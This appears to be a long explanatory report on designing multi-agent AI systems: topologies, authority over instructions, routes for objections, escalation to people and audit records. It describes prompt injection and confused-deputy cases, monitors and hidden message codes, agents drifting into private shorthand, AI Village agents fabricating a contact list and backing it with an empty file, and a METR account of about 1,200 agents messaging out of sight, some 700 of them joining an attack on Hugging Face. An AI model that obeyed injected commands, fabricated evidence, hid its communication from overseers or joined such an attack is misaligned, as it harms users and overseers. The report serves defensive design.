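*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied how topology affects the finished work, rather than single facts. It compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies, for a total of 260 combinations. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

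Besides a single agent, they tested independent agents whose answers a program merely joined together, subagents under an orchestrator, and agents that all debated each other. (The fifth arrangement, an orchestrator whose subagents could also talk to each other, took the most turns and did slightly worse on average than the plain orchestrator.) The table shows how much better or worse each group did than a single agent, as a proportion of the single agent's score.

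| Task | Independent | Orchestrator | All-to-all debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Office work with many tools | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The type of task mattered much more than whether the agents worked under an orchestrator or debated each other. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations. In the planning game, agents had to craft objects in steps that depended on each other. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Across all tasks and types of group, groups performed 0.3% worse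 than a single agent on average.

The study's best-known finding is its report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the record of each run, not the number of mistakes. The paper puts the rate of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Its average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents (63.0% of tasks failed, against 53.4% for a single agent) and 1.01 for groups with an orchestrator.

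The larger figures are also hard to interpret. They are highest for agents that never communicate, and the paper counts no coordination failures in those agents' runs. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. The study supports the modest claim that somebody should compare the agents' answers before the group submits them.

On another measure, its results seem to contradict those of AgentCollabBench. Agents that worked independently left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases. Groups with an orchestrator did so in only 8.3%, even though they also sent their reports to a single agent. The results may differ because the merging agents had different tasks. The orchestrator in the Google and MIT study cross-checked the subagents' reasoning, over several rounds if necessary. An agent that only has to turn its inputs into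 a finished file can leave one out and still follow its instructions.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule for when to use a group. Once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work, though the evidence for the underlying effect was only suggestive after stricter statistical corrections. If the rule holds, fewer of today's tasks will need a group as models improve.

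The study is less useful for deciding how large a group should be. It concludes that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, but the agents in each run shared an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens. With four agents, that leaves 1,200 each, less than one of the reports from the 64 shops. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents in web development, while the total kept rising. This measures token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents built the best websites. The best size probably depends on the token budget and on how well the task divides.

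### From equal agents to planners and workers

Software developers have run much larger groups. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments at Cursor, which makes coding tools. At first, all agents ranked equally. Each looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

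Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check, like the one on the retailer's list of deletion requests. This removed the waiting, but no agent took responsibility for the difficult tasks, and they made small, safe changes instead.

Cursor's next design was a hierarchy. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and completed it without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this design, hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Fortune (2026) covered the experiment in January.

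The hierarchy had no single agent through which all work had to pass. Cursor had tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it held up more work than it helped. The workers could handle most conflicts themselves. They delivered code to a common codebase, where ordinary software kept every change, so nobody had to summarise 200 contributions. The retailer's workers could similarly load their records into the new database and report only what went wrong.

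Later versions brought some central roles back. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system for thousands of agents that made most of the changes to the browser. The Decoder describes another experiment, in which planners with information about one another blocked each other with competing edits. Cursor had the agents record decisions in shared design documents and used a neutral agent only to settle conflicting changes, so it didn't hold up other work.

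This is Cursor's account of its own product, and it includes no controlled comparison. Cursor changed the instructions and models during the project, and Lin writes that the instructions mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. The browser was a research project whose developers expected flaws. The slowdown with twenty equal agents is still useful evidence, because Cursor had no reason to invent a failure.

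### Anthropic's five patterns

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) classifies groups by how agents get work and share results.

| Pattern | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator–verifier | One agent produces work, and another accepts it or returns it with comments. | Work with explicit quality criteria | Without clear criteria, the verifier approves everything. |
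| Orchestrator–subagent | An orchestrator assigns short tasks and combines the results. | Separate tasks with clear outputs | Findings that concern other subagents get lost at the orchestrator. |
| Agent teams | Workers take tasks from a queue and keep what they have learned for the next one. | Long, independent jobs | Workers don't notice when their changes conflict. |
| Message bus | Agents subscribe to topics, and a router delivers the messages. | Unpredictable events, such as security alerts | If the router drops a message, nothing visibly fails. |
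| Shared state | All agents read and write one store. | Research in which findings build on each other | Agents may keep reacting to each other without getting anywhere. |

The last two patterns need far fewer links than a mesh. A router has one link to each of 64 agents, like an orchestrator, but it forwards messages unchanged instead of summarising them. A shared store also needs only 64 links, yet any of the 2,016 pairs of agents can exchange information through it. The drawback is that agents have to subscribe to the right topic or look in the right place.

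In its guide, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents, and changing the pattern only where it causes trouble. For example, a group could keep its orchestrator but add a shared store for one part of the work. The guide gives examples but no measurements, though its advice fits the evidence. Neither an orchestrator nor a debate was clearly better overall in the Google and MIT study, and an orchestrator makes it easier to see who is responsible for the result. Anthropic also recommends giving shared stores an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds without new findings.

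### Why topology mattered in one study and hardly in another

In AgentCollabBench, how the agents were linked strongly affected whether a marked string survived. But when Shen and colleagues varied the links in their consultancies, the ethics scores hardly changed.

The two studies measured different things. The string existed in one place, and an agent that didn't receive it had no way to work it out. The ethical standard came from the models' training, so every agent had it without being told. Whether an agent applied it depended on its role and instructions. Other results in AgentCollabBench fit this explanation. The spread of false beliefs also depends on how readily an agent accepts what it is told, and topology had little effect on the spread with three of the four models. Rule-breaking under pressure varied with topology in only two of the four.

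The consultancies may also have differed less in practice than in design, because agents that went along with the client's plan stopped emailing those that refused, even when they were linked. Adding links doesn't help an objection if nobody uses them or if the proposal's writer leaves the objection out.

If this is right, topology should matter most for a constraint that only the orchestrator knows, and much less for one that every agent has in its assignment. To test this, researchers could give the EU rule either to one agent or to all of them, in a chain, a tree and a hub, and count how many agents send data abroad. Neither study did this. Meanwhile, copying constraints into every assignment takes less work than redesigning the network, and it makes the choice of network less risky.

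### Which topology suits which task

Work whose steps depend on each other, like the planning game, is best done by one agent. If it has to pass between agents because the steps need different tools or permissions, a short chain is appropriate, with the principal's instruction and the original files available at every step.

A hub suits a task with a few separate parts, such as the retailer's three sources. The agents can add a shared list for facts that several of them need. A tree makes sense when one orchestrator can no longer write careful assignments or read the reports. The tree should have as few layers as possible. For large coding projects, planners and workers can deliver to a common codebase, and another agent can step in only when changes conflict.

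A full mesh is practical for a handful of agents that have to combine evidence for one decision, as in the choice between Thursday and Friday. It did slightly better than an orchestrator in web research, where agents could tell each other about promising leads. With dozens of agents, a shared store or a router serves the same purpose with far fewer messages. A converging graph is often unavoidable, because one agent has to produce the final result. That agent must then be explicitly required to account for every input, including those it rejects.

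The retailer may not need a tree for its 64 shops. Each worker could fill in a status form, and a program could count the forms. Suppose 58 workers finish without problems and send 50 tokens each, while six have questions and send full reports of 1,500 tokens each. The orchestrator then reads 11,900 tokens, about as many as in a tree with eight leads, but it sees the six difficult cases in full instead of a lead's summary of them. This works only if workers recognise their problems. A worker that copies code 9 as an ordinary value will report that everything went well, so the orchestrator should also read the logs of a few randomly chosen workers among the 58 that reported no problems.

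## Instructions, objections and referral to a person

A subagent that notices a problem still has to report it to someone with the authority to decide what to do. On the way, the orchestrator may mistakenly obey the report as if it were an order, or dismiss an objection that should have stopped the work.

### Instructions and information

Only some of the text in an agent's context window comes from someone with the authority to direct the agent. The rest is information, even if it is phrased as a command.

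Suppose the service subagent opens a complaint that ends "Please send my complete file to my lawyer in New York." If the subagent obeys, a record leaves the EU, although the customer meant no harm. The subagent should treat the sentence only as information about what the customer wants. It should put the request in its report, because the retailer may have to answer it, and carry on.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides a command in a web page or document so that an agent will read it and carry it out.

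An orchestrator can make the same mistake with a report. Suppose the orchestrator has permission to delete records in the old database, but the loyalty subagent doesn't. The subagent's report ends with "Next step: delete the old records." If the orchestrator treats this as an order, the subagent has in effect gained a permission that nobody gave it. Security engineers call a program that does this a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of one that lacks it. The subagent's "next step" is a recommendation, and the orchestrator should compare it with the principal's instruction before acting.

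### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies this distinction to groups of agents. Its three kinds of principal are Anthropic, "operators" (mostly companies that build products on Claude) and users. When one Claude model directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user, so they should generally follow its instructions. The directing model should treat what they send back as it treats documents and search results, with any instructions in it counting as information. Authority depends on an agent's role in the conversation, so the same model can direct one agent and have no authority over another.

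OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction's authority level depends on its source. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and tool. It also quotes a rule that instructions inside attachments, quoted text and tool outputs count as information by default. A second commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes a later order in which untrusted data comes last and the model ignores it by default. Presumably the model ignores only the commands in the data, since an agent that ignored the data itself could do very little.

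Both developers therefore want a model to read a command in a retrieved text without obeying it. They differ more in how they settle conflicts between instructions that do carry authority. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions, and an explicit instruction overrides an implicit one of the same rank. Anthropic also gives operators more weight than users, but says this is not a strict hierarchy and leaves more to the model's judgement. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. An organisation that wants to know in advance which instruction a model will follow may prefer OpenAI's ranking, but a model that uses judgement handles unforeseen conflicts better.

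These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, so an owner should also use permissions to enforce the most important limits.

### Second-hand approvals

Suppose the loyalty subagent writes to the orchestrator, "The head of customer operations has approved the service in Virginia." Under Anthropic's rules, a subagent's message is information, so the orchestrator has only a report of an approval, and that report may be wrong.

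Anthropic covers a similar case, in which a user's message contains text presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic. Without verification, Claude should trust this text no more than it trusts the user. It can be less wary of a request for more caution, because it would accept that from the user anyway. The retailer could likewise let any agent ask another to pause, but require proof of permission to go ahead. A faulty agent could then hold up the work for no reason, but the retailer can recover from a delay more easily than from sending customer records abroad.

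An orchestrator also can't pass on authority it doesn't have. It can release the €600 reserve, but it can't raise the budget to €7,000. A subagent that gets a "yes" from the orchestrator shouldn't treat it as the principal's approval. Anthropic sets a comparable limit for operators, who can't grant users more trust than they have themselves.

The owner can avoid most of these problems by storing approvals in a list that agents can read but not edit. Each entry would give the person's name, the action, the maximum amount and an expiry date. The payment software would check the list instead of relying on a message.

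An approval also covers only what the person was told. If the orchestrator asks, "May I spend €90 on address corrections?", the head of customer operations will probably agree without learning that the names and addresses would go to Virginia. A good test of such a message is whether the person would still approve if they fully understood it. Here they wouldn't, so the approval covers the cost but not the transfer. The same test works for messages that no person normally reads. An orchestrator's instruction to a subagent to "describe the correction service as part of the import tool" would fail it.

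### How much a name should count

Orchestrators also take a subagent's apparent identity into account. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four subagents: three that worked for the user and one that had a harmful private goal. The orchestrator often saw labels, some of them false, that gave information such as each subagent's model name or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family.

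Orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The difference in the group's final actions was smaller. The harmful response determined the action in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the paper's examples, the set of models changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

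Orchestrators acted on a harmful response in 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software. This figure covers only cases with a contradiction, and contradictions were often missing. By the paper's count, the harmful subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 runs. When orchestrators were free to choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks contained no evidence against any response.

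When orchestrators consulted all four subagents, they accepted unsafe advice about half as often, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. Some of the extra responses supported the harmful one.

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The table shows the harm score at the end of the task under three programs for running agents, where a higher score is worse.

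| Program | No remedy | Labels hidden | Labels verified | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

The researchers favour hiding the labels, which improved 20 of 24 measurements and made orchestrators miss fewer risks. But the final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs, so hiding labels seems to have improved the orchestrators' decisions more than the outcomes. Verifying the labels raised the harm in all three, though only by a tiny amount in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that proof of identity makes a label more convincing without making the advice better.

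Verified identity prevents impersonation, so the retailer should verify the sender of every instruction and approval. Verification can confirm that an assignment came from the orchestrator and an approval from the head of customer operations, but not that a subagent's claim is true or that a genuine subagent hasn't picked up a planted command. When the orchestrator compares evidence, the software could label the subagents A, B and C and keep their names on record.

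### A route for objections

In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, agents sometimes left objectors out of later emails. Objectors need a channel that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the agents they inconvenience, and an owner can build one with a form and some ordinary software.

The eight-part report that the loyalty subagent used has no place for an objection, so it needs a ninth part where the subagent states what it objects to, the constraint or fact behind the objection, and whether it has stopped. Anthropic allows Claude to voice a concern about a user's approach and still do the work as requested, or to refuse openly. Claude shouldn't do a worse job and present it as its best. Two fixed options, "I disagree but have continued" and "I have stopped", would make the subagent's choice clear.

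The orchestrator should be able to answer an objection but not delete it. The software can copy each objection word for word into the final report, with the orchestrator's answer underneath. If 64 workers raise the same objection, the report can show it once, with the number of workers beside it. Under this rule, the bank in the loan scenario would have received the group's proposal along with the objections of the agents that had refused to work on it.

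Some matters should go directly to a person. The retailer could name four:

- a probable breach of the law or of one of the principal's constraints
- an instruction to hide something from the principal
- spending above the total budget
- a complaint about the orchestrator

An orchestrator shouldn't decide whether a complaint about its own conduct reaches anyone. The complaint also has to go to someone who can act on it. If it concerns customer records, that person might be the retailer's data protection officer.

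The timing of an objection matters a great deal. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, when all four subagents had responded and some of the evidence was contradictory, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. The software should therefore hold the disputed step until someone has answered the objection. It should hold only that step, because otherwise a single mistaken subagent could stop the whole move.

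Neither Shen and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues tested such a route. The closest support comes from Sun and colleagues, whose four-item handovers prevented forbidden actions. But those handovers passed on a requirement that a reviewer had found, and no agent had to object to its own orchestrator. Objecting may be harder for models trained to help whoever gives them a task.

As with deviations, the form should include a specific question, such as "Which constraint came closest to conflicting with your work?" The question wouldn't help a subagent that never received the constraint.

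### When to ask

Asking a person costs time, and so does waiting for the answer. An agent should refer a decision when

*p* × *L* > *C*

- *p* is the chance that the agent would decide wrongly on its own.
- *L* is the avoidable loss, meaning the part of the damage that asking would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay.

Suppose the loyalty subagent is deciding whether to permanently delete the 1,200 records with status code 9. Its only source for the code's meaning is a manual from 2016, and it estimates a 10% chance that the manual is out of date. Each customer is worth about €50 to the retailer, so a mistaken deletion would cost about €60,000, and nobody could restore the records after the old database closes. The expected loss is about €6,000. A five-minute question costs about €5 of the manager's time and perhaps €15 in delay, so the subagent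 should ask.

The same subagent also has to decide whether to store phone numbers with a country code. There is a 20% chance that staff would prefer the other format, but a short script could convert the numbers later for about €10. The expected loss is €2 and asking still costs €20, so the subagent should choose a format and list it under "deviations" in its report.

The rule's weak point is *p*, because an agent can be quite confident when it is wrong, as in Chu and Shen's lookup task. But the exact value of *p* matters little when the loss is large. With €60,000 at stake and a cost of €20, asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is above one in 3,000, and hardly any agent can justifiably claim to be that reliable about an old manual. The owner can therefore estimate the losses in advance and name the decisions that always require a person, such as final deletions. Agents then need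 to estimate *p* only for decisions with smaller losses.

Making a decision reversible is often a useful alternative to referring it to a person. The subagent can leave the 1,200 records inactive until someone has time to answer, which prevents most of the avoidable loss in the meantime. Organisations seem to follow similar reasoning when they decide where to use agents. According to *Putting agentic AI systems to work*, they concentrate on structured tasks whose results they can check and whose errors do limited or reversible harm.

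Developers also influence how readily a model asks questions. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous, but says that asking more often than necessary on simple tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details themselves when they work as agents, while keeping side effects under control. An owner that wants the model to ask about a particular matter should say so in the assignment, because the model may otherwise continue without asking.

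### A hundred hours a day

A rule that makes sense for one decision can overwhelm the people who have to answer. Suppose an organisation runs 400 agents, each of which refers three decisions a day, and each answer takes five minutes:

400 × 3 × 5 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours a day

That is full-time work for more than twelve people. One person working an eight-hour day would have 24 seconds for each request.

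Three referrals a day isn't an extreme assumption. Reboot, the group of agents that translated programs into Rust, sent a person one problem for every 8 to 17 hours of work, or about one and a half to three a day if it ran around the clock. That was the rate for a whole group, though, so 400 single agents might well each ask less often. Most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 also had much shorter runs.

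The larger danger is that people stop reading. Suppose a careful person would refuse 2% of the 1,200 daily requests. Someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time and saves almost all of the 100 hours, while someone who reads every request spends over four hours for each of the 24 bad ones. After a few hundred harmless requests, approving becomes a habit. Hospitals have had this problem with drug-safety warnings, most of which doctors dismiss because so few matter for the patient they are treating.

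Habitual approval also reduces the benefit of each request. If the person catches only half of the mistakes, asking prevents only half of the loss. Each unnecessary question reduces the benefit further, because it uses up attention that a later one needs. Asking therefore costs more than the €20, and the cost rises with the number of requests.

An owner can check whether its people still read what they approve. It could occasionally insert a test request that they ought to refuse, such as a transfer to a server outside the EU, and block the action in software in case they approve it. If they approve most of the test requests, their approvals offer little protection and the owner should ask them to approve fewer things.

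### Garicano's knowledge hierarchies

The economist Luis Garicano studied a similar problem in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers run into problems, some more common than others. Teaching everyone to solve all of them would cost too much, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to a smaller group of specialists. If the specialists can't solve a problem either, they pass it up again, so managers near the top see only the rare problems that nobody below them could solve.

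Each question takes up some of the specialist's time, which limits how many workers one specialist can support. In a simple version of the model, that number is

*n* = *T* / (*m*(1 − *F*)*h*)

- *T* is the specialist's working time per day.
- *m* is the number of problems each worker meets per day.
- *F* is the share that workers can solve themselves.
- *h* is the time the specialist spends on each question.

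Suppose each of the 400 agents makes 60 decisions a day, settles 95% of them and refers the other three to a person. At five minutes each, a person with 480 minutes can support 480 / (60 × 0.05 × 5) = 32 agents, which again means twelve or thirteen people for 400 agents. If better assignments raise the share to 98%, each agent refers only 1.2 decisions a day, less than half as many. One person can then support 80 agents, and five people are enough. A small gain in what the agents know therefore saves a lot of human time.

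The easiest way to do this is to answer each question only once. If all 64 workers with shop files ask what code 9 means, answering them takes more than five hours, compared with five minutes if the orchestrator asks once and adds the answer to every assignment.

A middle layer can also reduce the workload of the people at the top. In Reboot, the agent that acted on the user's behalf resolved about three quarters of the escalated problems. At the same rate, the 400 agents would send people about 280 requests a day instead of 1,200, and those 280 would take 23 hours of work. This saving is worthwhile only if the middle agent usually gives the answer that the person would have given, so an owner should compare the agent's answers with a person's on a sample before relying on the agent.

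The workers in Garicano's model share the firm's goal, so the model ranks problems only by how rare they are. Groups of agents also have to consider who is entitled to decide. The next table applies both criteria to the retailer.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should phone numbers have a country code? | Subagent | It is common and easy to reverse. |
| May the loyalty subagent spend €600 of the reserve? | Orchestrator | It can see the whole budget and has authority over the reserve. |
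| What does code 9 mean? | A person who knows the old system, once | The answer isn't in any reliable source, and many agents need it. |
| If only American servers work on Friday, should the move wait? | Head of customer operations | Two of the principal's own conditions conflict. |

The last decision belongs to the principal, even if most people would decide it the same way, because an agent that decided it would be choosing which of the principal's conditions to drop.

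The model also assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem. The shop subagent mistook code 9 for an ordinary value, so it had no question to send, and even a perfect route to a person wouldn't have helped. The retailer has to find such cases by checking work that its agents consider finished, but a team that spends 100 hours a day on approvals will have no time left for these checks.

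## Keeping messages between agents readable and on record

Suppose that a month after the move, a customer of the retailer learns that a company in Virginia has her address, and she asks why. The head of customer operations has to find out which agent sent it and on whose instruction. By then the agents have shut down and their context windows are gone, so the retailer has to rely on whatever it stored at the time.

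### What a record should contain

To reconstruct a decision, a person needs to know who sent each message, who received it and when, which larger task it belonged to, and which instruction the sender relied on. The person also needs the sender's inputs and output. The table shows such a record for the loyalty subagent's assignment, in the version without the EU rule.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message and time | No. 14, Monday, 10:42 |
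| Sender | Orchestrator, copy 1 |
| Receiver | Loyalty subagent, copy 1 |
| Parent task | Task 1: move all customer records to the new supplier |
| Instruction relied on | Message 1, from the head of customer operations, which includes "Let no record leave the EU" |
| Inputs | Message 1; list of the three sources |
| Output | "Move the loyalty scheme's records to the new supplier's EU database by noon on Thursday. Correct any addresses that the import tool rejects. Report the number of records moved." |

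Comparing the instruction with the output shows that the orchestrator dropped the EU rule. A reader without the instruction would see a sensible assignment and a subagent that sent addresses abroad, and would probably blame the subagent.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity and linking each copy to a named person who answers for it. If all three subagents share one account, the record can't show which of them contacted Virginia. Even a complete record may not identify a culprit. In the games-console example, every agent acted sensibly and the harm came from the combination of their actions. An organisation should therefore decide beforehand who is accountable for the group's result.

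The record should contain the full text of each message, but for large files it needs only the location and a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A log that copied every customer record would also keep the data of the 1,200 customers who may have asked for it to be deleted.

### The agent's account and the software's record

The loyalty subagent also writes an account of its own work, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the account. If it mistook the correction service for part of the import tool, it will leave the service off its list of outside addresses, and asking it again would probably produce the same list. The software around the agent records every message, tool call and connection as it happens, whether or not the agent reports it. Comparing this record with the agent's account can therefore reveal errors the agent missed.

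The software's record works as a check only if agents can't edit it and the system has ordinary security. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a system can't produce trustworthy records of actions if it doesn't validate what goes into its tools. If agents don't have to prove their identity to each other, nobody can establish which one was responsible for an action.

Software can fill in every line of the table except the instruction relied on, so system records are much better evidence of what happened than of why. Software can list the messages in the orchestrator's context window, but it has to rely on the orchestrator's own account of which ones it followed, and that account may be wrong.

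Agents can also be misled when nobody records where a file came from. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. If the software had labelled the file with who created it and from what, the file could have been distinguished from a real list. The agents might have ignored the label too, but a person could have read it and settled the question in a minute.

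### Text or internal states

So far, the agents have written to each other in words. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that words suit agents poorly. A language model works internally with long lists of numbers and converts them into words at the end. Many different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the sender's state from it. The researchers expect the errors to build up with each exchange, though they offer no measurements of their own. Most work also doesn't require the receiver to recover the sender's full state. The orchestrator, for example, needs only a few facts from the loyalty subagent to decide about the €600.

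Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built LatentMAS, a system in which agents exchange internal states directly. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again for each new word. An agent in LatentMAS reasons without choosing words, by feeding its last internal state back in as the next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps. It then passes its cache to the next agent, which puts it in front of its own cache and continues from there, and only the last agent writes text.

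The researchers tested LatentMAS on maths, science, medicine and programming questions. The agents worked either in a chain or as specialists whose output a final agent combined.

| Result of LatentMAS | Chain | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with a single model | +14.6% | +13.3% |
| Accuracy compared with the same group using text | +2.8% | +4.6% |
| Output tokens compared with the group using text | −70.8% | −83.7% |
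| Speed compared with the group using text | 4 times | 4.3 times |

The main benefit is speed. The abstract highlights a 14.6% gain, but most of it comes from using a group, because groups that used text also beat the single model. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were self-contained questions, so the results may not apply to a week of work with tools.

Agents built on different models need a way to combine their caches. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains an extra component to merge one model's cache into another's, with a gate at each layer that admits or blocks the other model's information. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixes the two caches without any training and reports that the receiver starts its answer much sooner than with text. This method requires both caches to have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only models from the Qwen3 family.

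### Did the receiver use the message?

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the sender's findings. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing LatentMAS messages with messages about a different problem. On competition maths, the smaller of two models scored 15 percentage points higher with the right message than with none, and 8.33 points higher with the wrong message than with none. The larger model gained 10 points from the right message and 8.13 from the wrong one.

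These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, and the pattern changed on easier maths, where the wrong message lowered the smaller model's score by 6.17 points. The exact shares are therefore uncertain. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from something other than the message's content, perhaps the extra computation. Anyone reading a subagent's text report could notice that it was about the wrong customer file, but with internal states the researchers needed an experiment to find out whether the content mattered.

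### What each choice gives up

Text takes time and tokens, and it leaves out some of what the sender's model computed, but a third party can read it, which isn't true of internal states. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) counts this readability among the services that a shared language provides. A program can't search a cache for the EU rule, and a person can't read one to judge whether the principal would approve of the message. LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns internal states into text, but someone then has to check whether the translation is accurate.

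A cache also contains what the sender read. If the service subagent passed its cache to the orchestrator, it would pass on the complaint letters as well, and there would be no simple way to remove them.

According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of this research, the field has settled on a compromise where agents use text when people need to oversee the work, such as in final answers, and internal states for signals among themselves. This compromise poorly suits an organisation with constraints to protect. In the software project that promoted fake news, the final description listed the right goal, but the constraint disappeared in the tickets between agents. The retailer would also gain little from faster messages, since its deadline is days away. A company that rents its models usually can't access their caches anyway.

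### Whether text shows what drives an agent

A readable message may not show why an agent sent it. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it follows. They still consider this reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses the text as a scratchpad and can't solve some tasks without writing certain steps down.

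Messages are more reliable than reasoning in one respect, because the receiver acts on the text it gets. That text shows what the receiver was told, even if it misrepresents the sender's reasons. A code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences would be an exception. Reid and colleagues suggest paraphrasing each message before delivery, which blocks many hidden codes but not all. The software should not paraphrase the principal's constraints, because they need to arrive word for word.

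Monitoring can make messages less informative. If a developer rewards agents for messages that a monitor rates as harmless, the agents may learn to write harmless-looking messages while behaving as before. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping monitors' scores out of training.

### Drift towards shorthand

Agents that start out using plain language don't always keep using it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language. Their language drifted substantially when further training rewarded them only for succeeding at a task, whether or not people could follow the conversation.

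Agents' language can also change as they work together. *GlossoGen* (2026) puts agents in an emergency where each has different information and time is short. It gives an example of a new language from the thirteenth round. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to invent efficient codes for describing images. The models often understood these codes better than people did.

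A private code may not work well for the agents either. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), agents usually settled on codes in which each message stood for a whole object. Most senders used six or fewer messages for eight objects, so some messages were ambiguous even to the receiver. These codes are also hard to decipher from a log, because working out one message reveals little about the others.

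In all of these studies, rewards, instructions or time pressure encouraged agents to use a code. The studies show that agents can drift, but not how often this happens in ordinary office work. The retailer's subagents start each task with an empty context window, so a private language has little time to develop unless it gets into a shared file. A more likely problem is an ambiguous entry such as "c9 ok", which could mean that someone has confirmed the meaning of code 9 or that the records are safe to load.

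The simplest remedies are to define important terms in every assignment and to leave enough room for whole sentences. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a stricter method, which tests agents on the same events and restricts them to terms they apply in nearly the same way. The tests are repeated to detect drift. Disagreement fell by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Agents could still agree on a meaning that no employee would recognise, so a person should take the same test.

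### Messages outside the reporting lines

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An owner that stored only the official assignments and reports would have missed this traffic. Reid and colleagues recommend a graph that shows how information flows between agents. If software draws the graph from the agents' actual connections and file use, the owner can compare it with the planned topology. In the retailer's hub, for example, a link between the shop and service subagents would stand out. Someone should check why the link exists, though it might be harmless, since both subagents may need the same file.

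### More messages than anyone can read

Reading 70,000 messages at 20 seconds each would take one person almost ten weeks of full-time work. METR's investigators also had roughly 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long. Reading them all would take one person more than 30 years, even if each were only one million tokens long. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they had to rely on samples, automatic flags and summaries.

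Random samples of messages, like random audits of reports, can easily miss rare problems. If an organisation's agents send 70,000 messages a week and 20 of them reveal a serious problem, a person who reads 1,000 at random has only a 25% chance of seeing any of the 20. METR used sampling to estimate its overall coverage instead. It traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

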